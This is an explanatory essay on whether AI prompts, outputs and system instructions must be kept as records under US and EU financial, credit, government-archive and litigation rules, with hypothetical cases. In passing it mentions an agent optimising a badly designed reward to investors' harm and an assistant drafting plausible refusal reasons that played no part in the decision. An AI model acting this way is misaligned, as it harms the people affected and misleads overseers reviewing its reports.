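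The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted its first recordkeeping rules for brokers in 1935. A customer who loses money on a fund usually can't tell bad advice from bad luck, and the firm that sold the fund gets paid either way, so someone has to be able to check what the firm told its customers and its staff. According to the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers*, Congress let the SEC require whatever records it thinks necessary in the public interest or to protect investors. These records were therefore meant for outsiders from the start, unlike a patient's chart, which is mainly for the next clinician. But the rules list the kinds of documents brokers must keep, and the list doesn't include prompts.

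### Messages about business and advice

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep all communications they send and receive that relate to their "business as such", including internal memos. They must keep these and most other records for at least three years, and core accounts such as ledgers for at least six, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (2012). The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises broker-dealers, sets a six-year minimum in its Rule 4511 for any record that FINRA's rules require without specifying a retention period.

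Investment advisers, who charge for advice, follow SEC Rule 204-2 instead. They must keep records for at least five years, the first two in an office where staff can easily access them (InvestmentNews, *AI gives reason for advisors to keep client records longer*, 2026). Their duty to keep messages is narrower. The law firm Skadden (2024) notes that it covers written communications on four listed subjects, including recommendations.

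Until 2023, broker-dealers had to keep electronic records in "write once, read many" storage, which nobody can overwrite or erase. The SEC added an alternative in 2022 and gave firms until 3 May 2023 to comply with the amended rule (SEC, 2022). Firms can now also use a system that allows changes, provided it keeps a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, including the name of whoever made it, and can recreate the original record.

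Suppose an adviser's note reads "client wants low risk" in March, and somebody changes "low" to "moderate" in June. The older kind of storage keeps the March note and saves the June note as a second file. The newer kind displays "moderate" but can rebuild the March wording and show who changed it. The rule therefore requires more than the hash chains described earlier, which would reveal the change but couldn't restore the original word. Neither kind of storage helps if the note was false or if the adviser typed the prompt on a private phone.

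### FINRA's advice on prompt logs

In December 2025 FINRA published its annual oversight report for 2026, which has a new section on generative AI. FINRA (2025) lists practices that firms thinking of using such tools "may want to consider". One is monitoring prompts and outputs, which "may include" storing logs of both and tracking which model version was used and when. FINRA states that the report creates no new requirements, and that readers should not infer a duty to adopt any practice in it that goes beyond existing rules.

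Much of the commentary omits the hedges. Plyler (2025), on a blog of the law firm Covington, tells firms they "should implement" ongoing monitoring of prompts and outputs. RegTech Analyst's *GenAI governance tops FINRA’s 2026 agenda*, which relays the views of a company that sells compliance software, describes AI governance as a matter of "live supervisory expectations".

This may be sound practical advice. Goodwin (2026), another law firm, reads the report as a signal of where FINRA will focus its next examinations, and a firm that can produce its logs will have an easier time with an examiner. But a customer who complains that a firm kept no prompts can't win by citing the report, and would have to show that an older rule already covered prompts.

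FINRA warns that a badly designed reward could lead an AI agent to optimise for decisions that hurt investors. Its suggestions for agents include tracking their actions and decisions, but it does not suggest recording what their designers rewarded. A firm that followed FINRA's general advice to document its AI systems thoroughly might record the reward anyway.

### Whether a prompt is a record

Neither the SEC nor FINRA has decided whether Rule 17a-4 covers prompts. *AI Prompts and Responses*, by the lawyers Diamond and Sheridan, sets out the arguments on each side. Its example is a compliance officer who uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft a firm's procedures and saves none of the exchange.

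The case against keeping prompts starts with the word "communications". A prompt is a command to a machine, like a search query or a spreadsheet formula, rather than a message to a person, and firms have not historically had to keep internet searches. The words "as such" may also exclude messages that concern a firm's business only indirectly, such as the compliance officer's questions about procedures. The rule also names internal memos specifically, which might mean it excludes other one-sided writing.

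On the other side, Diamond and Sheridan note that FINRA already holds firms responsible for what their chatbots tell customers, so a communication doesn't need a human at both ends. Exchanges with an assistant look like messages and can serve the same purpose as an internal memo. An examiner would also want to see them because they show what the firm intended and how carefully it checked. A prompt is also arguably an indirect message to the AI company's staff, who may read it.

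The last argument is the weakest, because it would make a record of anything typed into an online spreadsheet and would no longer apply if the firm ran the model on its own machines. But the arguments against have problems too. "Including" normally introduces examples, not a complete list. A broker-dealer, Arete Wealth Management, has already tried the argument about "as such". In February 2026 a federal court in Illinois rejected its claims that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague and that some of its staff's texts, on compliance and outside sales, fell outside the rule.

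Whether a prompt counts as a record may depend on what it replaced. An adviser who sets filters in a fund database ("bonds, fees under 0.5%") creates nothing that the firm must keep, and a prompt with the same content is hard to distinguish from those filters. An adviser who emails a colleague to ask for a fund that will help with the sales target has created a record. An adviser who types the same request into a prompt leaves the same evidence of motive, which a filter can't express. On this view only some prompts are records, but a firm that doesn't want its staff to sort them one by one has to keep them all.

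The wording of Rule 204-2 raises a similar question for investment advisers. According to the law firm Cooley, the common view that an unsent AI transcript of a meeting is probably not a required record is only a starting point, because the rule lists many other kinds of record and the transcript may be one of them. Troutman Pepper Locke suggests that advisers "may wish" to keep prompts, reference documents and earlier versions of an output, depending on how they use it.

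Firms are mostly being cautious. Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, reports that legal advisers are telling firms to classify logs of prompts and outputs as business records, and recommends doing so by default for any exchange tied to customer information. Misjudging whether they had to keep text messages has already cost firms heavily. In 2024 the SEC ordered 26 firms to pay a combined total of nearly $393 million for failing to keep communications, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*.

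The rules may soon become looser. SIFMA (2025), the securities industry's trade association, has asked the SEC to clarify which communications firms must keep and to create safe harbours, meaning conditions under which a firm would count as compliant. The SEC's 2026 agenda includes a proposal to clarify "business as such" and another to revise Rule 204-2. K&L Gates' *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) expresses hope that these will settle what to do about AI. The target date was October 2026, but such dates aren't binding, and neither proposal seems to have appeared by early December. The SEC has labelled the Rule 204-2 project deregulatory, so a clearer definition could well exclude most prompts.

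### Reasons for refusing credit

A US lender that turns down an applicant has to be able to say why. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant, and the notice must either state specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. Telling applicants they didn't reach the minimum score isn't enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored.

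For consumer credit, Regulation B requires the lender to keep the application, the information used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. If a computer made the decision from items that staff typed in, the lender may keep only those items. A reviewer can therefore expect to find a scoring system's inputs and the stated reasons for the decision, but nothing in the regulation clearly requires the lender to keep the model version or the objective.

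Lenders usually work out the reasons for a denial after calculating the score, and those reasons depend on the method used. The commentary accepts at least two methods. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average become the reasons. In this invented example, the pass mark is 70 and the applicant scores 57.

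| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 24 | 4 | 30 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 15 | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Income | 15 | 16 | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Existing debt | 12 | 15 | 3 | 18 | 6 |

The main reason for refusal is a short credit history under one method, but the other method ranks that reason last and puts a poor payment history first. Both notices would be lawful. To learn how the lender arrived at its reasons, a reviewer needs the method and the averages as well as the notice.

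Neither notice would show what the score predicted. Most people assume that a credit score estimates whether they will repay, but a card company could train its system to predict profit instead. That system might give a lower score to a customer who pays off her whole balance every month, because she will never owe any interest. If a low average balance lowered her score the most, the company could truthfully give that as the reason. She still wouldn't know that the company turned her down because it expected to make too little money from her. The commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against somebody, so a notice can list the factors accurately without disclosing what the system was trained to predict.

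Language models add another risk. If a loan officer refuses an application and then asks an assistant to draft the reasons from the file, the assistant would probably produce four plausible ones, whether or not they played any part in the decision. A notice listing reasons that played no part would break the rule but look normal. The lender could guard against this by recording the reasons when it makes the decision and having the assistant only put them into words.

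If the assistant helped make the decision, its instructions may be records too. Lenders must keep written information "used in evaluating the application", which arguably includes an instruction to be wary of irregular income. A lender would reply that the instruction is a policy, not information about an applicant. The applicant has the stronger argument if the instruction was added for that one case.

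### Guidance on banks' models

Banks have had to write down the objective elsewhere, at least until recently. In 2011 US banking regulators issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Under SR 11-7, developing a model began with a clear statement of its purpose. The documentation had to be detailed enough for somebody unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked, its assumptions and its limits. Banks were also to keep an inventory of their models, with the intended use of each and any restrictions, and to have knowledgeable people challenge models they hadn't built. A reviewer with this file would have quickly noticed that the card company's score predicted profit.

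On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that the new guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models. It therefore applies to a bank's machine-learning credit score but not to an assistant that reads bank statements and recommends a refusal.

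The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that banks' use of generative and agentic AI remains subject to general expectations for risk management and governance, and that regulators plan to ask for information about that use. Leaving a gap here is still odd, given how easily an assistant's instructions can be changed.

The new guidance is also less strict about the models it covers. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators, as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG (2026) adds that regulators will still criticise a bank if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models at the same time, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul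 Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Large banks have spent fifteen years building departments to document their models and are unlikely to close them. But an examiner who finds that a bank never recorded a model's purpose must now link that omission to an unsafe practice or a breach of the law before objecting.

### Trading and advice in the EU

EU rules on trading algorithms come closer than any of these to preserving a system's instructions. They are in MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, and the regulations under it. An authority can demand a description of a firm's trading strategies and the limits it has set on its systems. For every material change to its trading software, the firm must keep a record of what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. High-frequency trading firms must also keep time-ordered records of all their orders, including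 cancelled ones, for five years.

If a rule like this had applied to xAI when someone rewrote Grok's prompt at 3:15 a.m., the company would have needed a record of who made the change and who, if anyone, had approved it. The rule is about software, and a firm could argue that a prompt is only text, but that would be hard to argue about a prompt that tells a model what to buy.

Regulators had good reason to be strict about trading algorithms, because a faulty one can send thousands of orders before anyone notices and cause losses at other firms. Bad advice usually harms one client at a time, and the EU's rules on advice focus on that client. Before a retail client acts on advice, the firm must provide a written statement of how the recommendation suits the client's objectives, attitude to risk and ability to bear losses. It must also record phone calls intended to lead to certain transactions,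 and keep the recordings for five years, or up to seven if the authority asks. Using an automated system doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility for judging suitability.

For credit scoring, the AI Act leaves banks to keep logs under their existing financial record rules.

### An adviser's request for a fund

In a hypothetical case, an adviser at a US broker-dealer has a retail client who wants to invest $100,000 cautiously for ten years. The adviser asks the firm's AI assistant for "a fund that meets our sales target and suits this client". The assistant names two funds. The adviser recommends one to the client by email and places the order.

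The request contains two goals, and the order in which the assistant applies them makes no difference here. Suppose the firm offers 400 funds, of which 30 suit the client, six count towards the target, and two do both. Either of those two would pass a suitability check for a cautious investor, but the client would never hear about the other 28 suitable funds.

If the cheapest suitable fund charges 0.1% a year, the recommended one charges 0.9%, and both grow by 5% a year before fees, the client ends up with about $149,500 instead of $161,300. The sales target has cost her nearly $12,000, even though everything the adviser told her about the fund may have been true.

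| Part of the exchange | Rule that keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| The client's finances, goals and attitude to risk | Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4, as customer account records | Six years after the account closes or the information changes, whichever comes first |
| The sales target | Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4, if it affects pay or somebody sent it in a message | Three years |
| The adviser's request | Rule 17a-4, if a prompt is a communication | Three years, if so |
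| The assistant's answer, with both funds | Rule 17a-4, on the same condition, or if the adviser forwards it | Three years, if so |
| The system prompt and the list of funds supplied | No rule clearly | None |
| The model version and settings | No rule clearly; FINRA suggests that firms may want to track the version | None |
| The adviser's reason for choosing this fund | No rule clearly, unless the adviser puts it in a message | None |
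| The email to the client | Rule 17a-4 | Three years |
| The order | Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4, as an order ticket | Three years |

Under Regulation Best Interest, a 2019 SEC rule, broker-dealers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and consider its cost. They must keep the information they collect from and give to the customer. But the SEC chose not to require them to document why they made each recommendation, though it encouraged them to do so for complicated ones.

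If the client complains after two years, the records that the firm certainly has to keep will show a cautious investor, a cautious fund and an email. These records would look the same if the adviser had searched all 400 funds for the best one. The reviewer might find the target in the pay plan and suspect that it influenced the recommendation. The adviser's request would settle whether it did, but the firm can argue that it had no duty to keep that request.

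The firm also has a motive to make that argument. Regulation Best Interest requires broker-dealers to eliminate quotas based on sales of specific securities, or types of securities, within a limited period. If the target was such a quota, the prompt is evidence that the firm breached the rule, as well as evidence that one employee gave bad advice.

An EU client would be somewhat better off. She would have a written statement of why the fund suited her, and perhaps a recording of the call in which the adviser recommended it. MiFID II also forbids sales targets that could give staff an incentive to recommend one product when another would serve a retail client better. But the assistant could write a good statement without mentioning the firm's reasons for selling the fund.

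## Government archives, courts and prosecutors

Whether a US government agency must keep a prompt depends mainly on what staff did with it afterwards, whereas a US broker's duty may depend on whether the prompt counts as a communication. For example, a question that an official types into an AI assistant may have no legal status at first, become a federal record when she emails it to a colleague, and be eligible for destruction once she finishes the report it helped her write.

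### What makes a prompt a federal record

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions, and they may destroy records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains how the Act applies to prompts, answers and logs. The National Archives issued this guidance on 21 August 2026 with its *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (2026).

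Under the Act, recorded information has to pass two tests to be a federal record. An agency must have made or received it in the course of public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of what the agency did or for the information it contains. A prompt that an official types at work easily passes the first test, so most of the argument is about the second.

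Using an AI platform does not by itself create a record. The National Archives tells agencies to consider whether they used the material in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, integrated it into their systems, controlled it, or need it for legal or business reasons. It gives no formula for weighing these factors, and each agency decides for itself.

Under the guidance, a prompt is likely to be a record if somebody has captured and saved it in an agency system and has also either circulated it or used it for an official purpose beyond personal convenience. In the guidance's example, an employee asks an AI platform some early questions for a white paper and turns on the history feature in case she needs them again. Her assignment then changes, and she never uses the answers. Those exchanges are probably not records, which seems right, since few people would want a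 national archive to keep abandoned searches.

The case is harder when an official uses the answer but leaves the prompt on the vendor's platform. The answer becomes a record once she saves it and acts on it. The prompt doesn't fit the description above because nobody captured it, and the archives say that an agency hasn't necessarily "received" AI-generated information that a service such as ChatGPT or Claude merely retains. But reliance in decision-making is one of the factors, and material can be appropriate for preservation even if no agency policy covers it. A lawyer could therefore argue that a prompt behind an official decision was a record from the start. An official without legal advice will probably follow the specific description and leave the prompt on the platform.

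One example in the guidance treats prompts as evidence. An agency may decide that staff who handle freedom-of-information requests must keep the prompts they used to search for records with an AI system, because the agency may later have to describe the search in a sworn declaration. The guidance has no similar example for AI-assisted decisions on disability benefits, though an agency may have to account for those decisions too.

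The guidance doesn't mention system prompts. Commercial software such as Gemini or ChatGPT isn't a record, but algorithms, models and code that an agency writes probably are. An agency-written system prompt is closer to the second group, because the agency created it to control how a system behaves. But an agency could argue that a short prompt written in English isn't code.

### When the prompt behind a report can disappear

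Even if a prompt is a record, agencies may not have to keep it for long. The archives point to two kinds of short-lived record. A "transitory" record is one that an agency needs for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation. The agency can destroy it when it is no longer needed. An "intermediary" record is one used to create a later record, and the agency can destroy it once the later record exists.

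Suppose an analyst at a federal health agency is writing a report on rehabilitation. On 1 March she tells the agency's AI assistant to "draft a report showing that stays beyond 14 days bring little benefit". The agency finishes the report on 20 March and later cites it when limiting payment for longer stays.

| What happens to the prompt | Likely status under the guidance | Earliest lawful deletion |
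|---|---|---|
| It stays on the AI platform, and only the analyst sees it | Not a record | 1 March |
| She saves it in the agency's files and emails it to her manager | An intermediary record | 20 March |
| An investigator copies it into a case file | Part of the investigation's records | When the schedule for that file allows |
| Somebody sues over the payment limit, or is clearly about to | Evidence, whether or not it is a record | After the lawsuit |

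On this reading, the instruction that determined the report's conclusion could lawfully be deleted within 19 days, while the report might be kept for decades. As the archives put it, "The fact that AI was used is secondary," and the report follows the ordinary retention schedule for reports.

However, the archives' summary of the intermediary category is looser than the schedule it summarises. Under General Records Schedule 5.2, a record doesn't qualify as intermediary if somebody needs it to evaluate a decision or to show how the agency made it. The analyst's prompt would be very good evidence of how the agency reached its view of long stays, so there is a strong case for keeping it. The agency might answer that the decision was the payment limit and that the prompt only helped to produce a document. But an official who had read only the August guidance wouldn't know that the agency might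 have to keep the prompt.

Similarly, a log that automatically records everything staff do on an agency's AI platform doesn't become a federal record just because the agency keeps it. In the guidance's second example, the security department extracts the log of one employee's AI use to investigate suspected misuse of resources, and the extract becomes a record. A log of prompts therefore gains protection when the agency uses it in an internal investigation, but not because a member of the public might later want to examine the agency's conduct.

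### Requests for officials' prompts

Journalists have already obtained some officials' prompts. In early 2025, New Scientist used the UK's Freedom of Information Act to get ChatGPT exchanges that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had in his official role. He had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant. Most of this is harmless, but the answer about businesses may have shaped a minister's view of a policy problem, and it would not have appeared in ordinary minutes of his meetings.

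Later that year, the Washington State news organisations Cascade PBS and KNKX obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from cities including Everett and Bellingham. Staff had used the chatbot to draft letters, replies to residents and policy documents. Residents who received one of those replies could find out from the logs what the official had wanted it to achieve.

Both requests succeeded because the logs still existed and the authorities treated them as information they had to search. A similar request to a US federal agency could fail even if the log existed. The federal Freedom of Information Act covers agency records, and the agency could cite the August guidance to argue that an uncaptured prompt isn't an agency record.

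### The duty to preserve evidence

In US federal courts, an organisation must preserve relevant evidence once it is in a lawsuit or can reasonably foresee one. Until then, it can generally delete material under its normal policy. Once the duty begins, it must suspend that policy for anything relevant, usually by sending staff an instruction known as a litigation hold.

Suppose the insurer in the rehabilitation case deletes its logs after six months. If the family first complains in the eighth month, the insurer has probably done nothing wrong under this rule. But if the patient's daughter wrote on day 15 that she was hiring a lawyer, the insurer should have preserved the log from then on. A family that expects a dispute should therefore say so in writing as early as it can, and specifically mention the AI assistant and its instructions.

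Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act on lost electronic evidence if a party had a duty to keep it, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the evidence cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The court can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or end the case in the other side's favour, only if that party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

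An insurer that forgot to switch off automatic deletion would therefore face much milder consequences than one that deliberately erased the day-14 instruction. The two cases can look the same to a reviewer, who would need to find out who knew about the complaint and when. A court can also order a company to keep logs it would normally delete, as one did with OpenAI's ChatGPT logs in 2025.

A larger gap in Rule 37(e) is that it covers information a party lost, but not information nobody recorded. An insurer whose software never stored the nurse's question has nothing to preserve, however early the family complains. Best Law Firms' *Are Your Expert’s AI Prompts Discoverable?* warns that companies that fail to preserve or disclose AI materials risk an unfavourable jury instruction and the loss of an expert's testimony. A Connecticut case is now testing what happens when a party says the prompts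 don't exist.

### Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell

The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group based in Boston, is suing Shell companies under federal water pollution and waste laws over a fuel terminal in New Haven. Its expert witness is Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard. Alexander Kaurov, a computational scientist, worked as her research assistant.

Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) gives a chronology. In August 2024 the two sides agreed by email which materials their experts would have to hand over, without mentioning AI. According to CLF, Kaurov used OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a dedicated environment on Microsoft's Azure cloud, to help review documents between March and July 2025. The model returned lists of Bates numbers, the serial numbers lawyers put on each page of evidence. Oreskes delivered her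 report on 1 May. In August, CLF told Shell that she had used GPT-4o to filter documents and that no experimental prompts had been stored. In September she testified that she had used "AI as a sieve" to find all the documents that might be relevant to a question.

Shell wanted to know how the filtering worked. CLF replied that Oreskes had used search terms, not prompts, and that it had already produced all of them. According to Greenberg Traurig, the court accepted that a party needs evidence, not just suspicion, to show that the other side has withheld something. Here the evidence was the research assistant's declaration, which referred to "prompts".

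The choice of word matters because search terms and prompts are hard to check in different ways. If an expert searches for "flood AND risk", her opponents can run the same search on the same files and get the same list. The result of a prompt also depends on the model, its version and its settings, and a prompt can include instructions to favor a certain kind of document.

Suppose a company has 200 documents about flood risk, and staff take the risk seriously in half and dismiss it in the other half. If an expert asks a model for "documents about flood risk", it might return 90 of each. If her assistant instead asks for "documents in which staff dismissed flood risk", it might return 90 of the dismissive ones and ten of the others. Even if the expert read those 100 documents honestly, she would find that staff dismissed the risk in 90% of them. Her report would contain no false statements,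 and checking her quotations would not reveal the error.

On 18 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to disclose "any artificial intelligence prompts and/or queries" that Oreskes or her team had used to produce the report. He treated narrowing the documents as part of her methodology, which the other side is entitled to examine. eDiscovery Today's *Prompts Generated by an Expert Are Discoverable* (2026) reports that he also found that the parties' agreement about expert materials didn't protect the prompts. Dechert suggests that parties should now address AI explicitly in such agreements.

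Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) describes this order as apparently the first federal decision of its kind. ACEDS points out that Farrish entered it as text on the court's docket, without a written opinion. CLF objected and asked the district judge, Vernon Oliver, to stay the order. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports that CLF argued the order would force it to disclose material that does not exist. Oliver granted the stay on 3 June.

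In November, after hearing argument and receiving a further account from CLF of how the team had used the AI, Oliver overruled every objection and affirmed the order. He added a second ground. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules requires an expert's report to include the basis for each opinion, and he held that this basis includes the prompts that determined which documents Oreskes would review. CLF has until 18 December 2026 to comply.

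The second ground matters more than the first when deciding what to save. If prompts are only part of an expert's method, the other side has to ask for them, but if they are part of the basis for the expert's opinions, the party that hired the expert has to hand them over with the report. A party that leaves out required material generally can't use it at trial unless the omission was justified or harmless, and may lose the expert's testimony too. An expert who doesn't keep prompts therefore risks the whole report, even if nobody has asked about AI yet.

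Other federal courts don't have to follow this ruling, and it doesn't recover missing prompts. Minerva26 notes that nobody kept a complete record of the prompts, so CLF may be able to supply only the code, fragments and recollections that survive.

Shell could still test the filter without the prompts. It has the documents, and if it also has the lists of Bates numbers, it can draw a random sample from those the model left out. If its lawyers read 300 of these and find none that matter, they can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the rejected documents matter, which could still be 1,000 out of 100,000. If they find dozens that favour Shell, they will have good evidence that the filter was slanted, but they won't be able to tell from the sample whether a prompt or the model caused it.

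In the rehabilitation case, the insurer's software did the same kind of filtering when it selected therapy notes to send to the assistant. The family could ask how it selected them without relying on the rules on experts, because each side in an ordinary lawsuit can demand relevant material if the request is proportionate. It would be hard to argue that the system prompt and the rules for selecting notes are irrelevant.

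An expert's prompts can reveal much more than a filter. *‘Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault’* (Koebler, 2026) describes the ChatGPT prompts behind an expert's report for 3M in a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. The instruction in the headline closely resembles "Find grounds for discharge by day 14". One such prompt doesn't prove that a report is one-sided, because a careful expert might ask for the best case for each side and then weigh them. A reviewer would need the whole exchange to see whether the expert ever asked for the other side's case.

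### When prompts are confidential

Attorney–client privilege and the work-product rule can allow a party to withhold prompts from the other side. The privilege covers confidential communications between clients and lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The work-product rule covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit, and it is strongest for material that reveals a lawyer's thinking.

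In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), writers were suing OpenAI for training on their books, and their lawyers had tested whether ChatGPT could summarise those books. The complaint included some of the results, and OpenAI wanted the rest, including tests that hadn't worked. A magistrate judge sided with OpenAI, but the district judge reversed the decision because the prompts reflected the lawyers' ideas about how to question ChatGPT. The plaintiffs had to hand over only the prompts behind the results they had used. Arnold & Porter (2026) cites a 2025 ruling in a case against Anthropic that similarly protected lawyers' investigative prompts and the resulting outputs.

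*Your AI Prompts Arent Thinking* (Cox, 2026) describes an order that kept prompts drafted by lawyers confidential as long as no testifying witness had used them. Prompts that the lawyers had given to investigators or the client's witnesses lost this protection once those people testified about the tests. This seems fair, because if a witness tells the court that simple prompts were enough to produce a result, the other side should be able to find out how many attempts failed.

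Clients who use a chatbot on their own have a weaker claim to protection. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February 2026, a criminal defendant had created 31 documents by prompting a publicly available AI platform. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied, because the platform wasn't a lawyer and disclaimed giving legal advice, its privacy policy allowed disclosure to third parties, including the government, and no lawyer had told the defendant to use it. Arnold & Porter cautions that the result for a party's own prompts depends heavily on the facts. According to Minerva26, the rulings so far depend on who used the AI tool and why.

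Here is how these decisions might apply if the family sued the insurer in a US federal court.

| Prompt | Likely to stay confidential? |
|---|---|
| The nurse's question on day 12 | No, it was ordinary business |
| The day-14 instruction, approved by the insurer's lawyer | Probably not, if its purpose was to manage costs and not to give legal advice |
| The insurer's lawyer asks an assistant for weak points in the family's claim | Yes |
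| The insurer's lawyer reruns the case 400 times to test the day-14 clause | Yes, unless the insurer relies on the results in court |
| The patient's daughter asks a public chatbot whether the family has a case | Perhaps not, on the reasoning in *Heppner* |
| The family's medical expert uses an assistant to choose which notes to read | No, on the reasoning in the Connecticut case |

The fourth row favors the insurer, which can test its own instruction in private and use the result only if it helps. The family can't run the same test until it obtains the system prompt, the notes and access to the model. A court-appointed expert could run it for both sides, which would also avoid a dispute over whose replay to believe.

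### What federal prosecutors will ask

On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on companies that develop, deploy or use what it calls "Super Intelligence". Goudsward (2026) reported in October, in *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, that the department had told its employees to use the new term for AI after an order from President Trump. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, traces the definition to an existing statute broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools. The insurer's assistant would almost certainly count, and a scoring system might too.

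Attorney General Todd Blanche's memorandum is about compliance programmes, the controls a company uses to prevent and detect crime among its staff. Prosecutors consider these when they decide whether to charge a company and what settlement to offer. Blanche now wants prosecutors to examine whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what an AI system did and what people did around it, including their instructions, their decisions and any warnings.

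That covers most of a decision record. It includes instructions, which the EU AI Act's logging rule doesn't mention, and warnings, which few of the rules in medicine or finance address. If an engineer had emailed the insurer's managers to say that the day-14 clause was producing unsafe recommendations, that email would matter to a prosecutor at least as much as the clause.

The memorandum also suggests that prosecutors ask whether independent personnel could rebuild an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies. The insurer in the rehabilitation case would struggle to show this if the software firm had the prompt, the model company had the answer, and neither had promised to keep anything. Another suggested question is whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

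Instructions given to an AI system matter in criminal cases because they can be evidence of intent. Blanche states that using AI doesn't change the elements of an offence, and that a system's unexpected behaviour doesn't create criminal liability by itself. For many crimes, prosecutors have to prove that the people responsible acted knowingly or wilfully. If an assistant began recommending early discharge because of a flaw in the model, the insurer's managers may have had no criminal intent. If a manager wrote the instruction knowing that it would deny people care they were owed, the instruction is evidence against that manager. A company that kept its prompts could show which of these happened, which would be as useful to an innocent company as to a prosecutor.

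*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports the memorandum's warning that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" don't by themselves make a programme effective. An insurer that told its assistant to obey all applicable rules and also to find grounds for discharge would still have to show that somebody checked which instruction the assistant followed.

The memorandum "creates no new legal obligations", as Smalley quotes it, and doesn't impose a duty to keep records or require any particular recordkeeping procedure. It gives the family no rights, and a federal criminal investigation of one patient's discharge is very unlikely. The memorandum will have influence through corporate lawyers, who have to advise clients before anyone knows which decisions prosecutors will examine.

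Under the National Archives' guidance, issued less than four months earlier, an agency that uses AI to draft an official report may be able to discard the prompt when it finishes the report. A company that did the same with a report later central to a fraud investigation could expect prosecutors to ask why. The two documents serve different purposes, and the National Archives expressly leaves evidence for lawsuits out of its guidance. Still, the government is asking companies to be able to account for instructions that it doesn't clearly require its own agencies to keep.

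The memorandum singles out zero data retention by the company running the model. Blanche wants prosecutors to ask whether choosing this arrangement was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence. He doesn't forbid the arrangement.

It should be easy to justify keeping no record of what a tool was told if it only corrects spelling in a staff newsletter. An insurer using AI to help end patients' care could cite privacy to defend an arrangement in which the AI provider keeps no copy, if the insurer stored the full exchange in its own protected files. If the insurer kept no copy either, it would have to explain why nobody could later find out what the assistant had been told. Robinson lists the treatment of companies that limit retention to comply with privacy laws among the open questions.

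## How long to keep the record, and the case for deleting it

An organisation that keeps a full decision record only for the minimum period may have nothing left when somebody complains. In medicine, finance and government, that period often ends years before the deadline for a claim.

| Record | Minimum retention | Time to bring a claim | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk AI system in the EU, once the rules apply | Six months | Three years from learning of an injury and its cause, under EU product liability law | At least two and a half years |
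| An AI scribe's transcript in England | Until the doctor signs off the note | Three years from learning of an injury, for negligence | About three years or more |
| A US lender's file on a refused consumer application | 25 months | Five years, for discrimination | Nearly three years |
| A US broker's business messages | Three years | Six years, for arbitration at FINRA | Three years |
| A prompt used to draft a US agency's report | Until the agency finishes the report, on one reading | Generally six years, to challenge the agency in court | About six years |
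| A California employer's automated-decision data | Four years | Three years to complain to the state, then one year to sue | Usually none |

People who discover harm late are worst off. Suppose the patient in the rehabilitation case lives in the EU and falls on her stairs five months after going home. Her three years to bring a claim start then at the earliest, but the log of the nurse's question may be deleted only a month later.

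California's employment rules come closest to closing the gap. Since October 2025, the state's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated systems that help decide matters such as hiring and promotion for four years after the record is created or the employment decision is made, whichever is later. If a worker complains, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case is over. This matters because a worker who complains near the end of the third year might not sue until the fifth.

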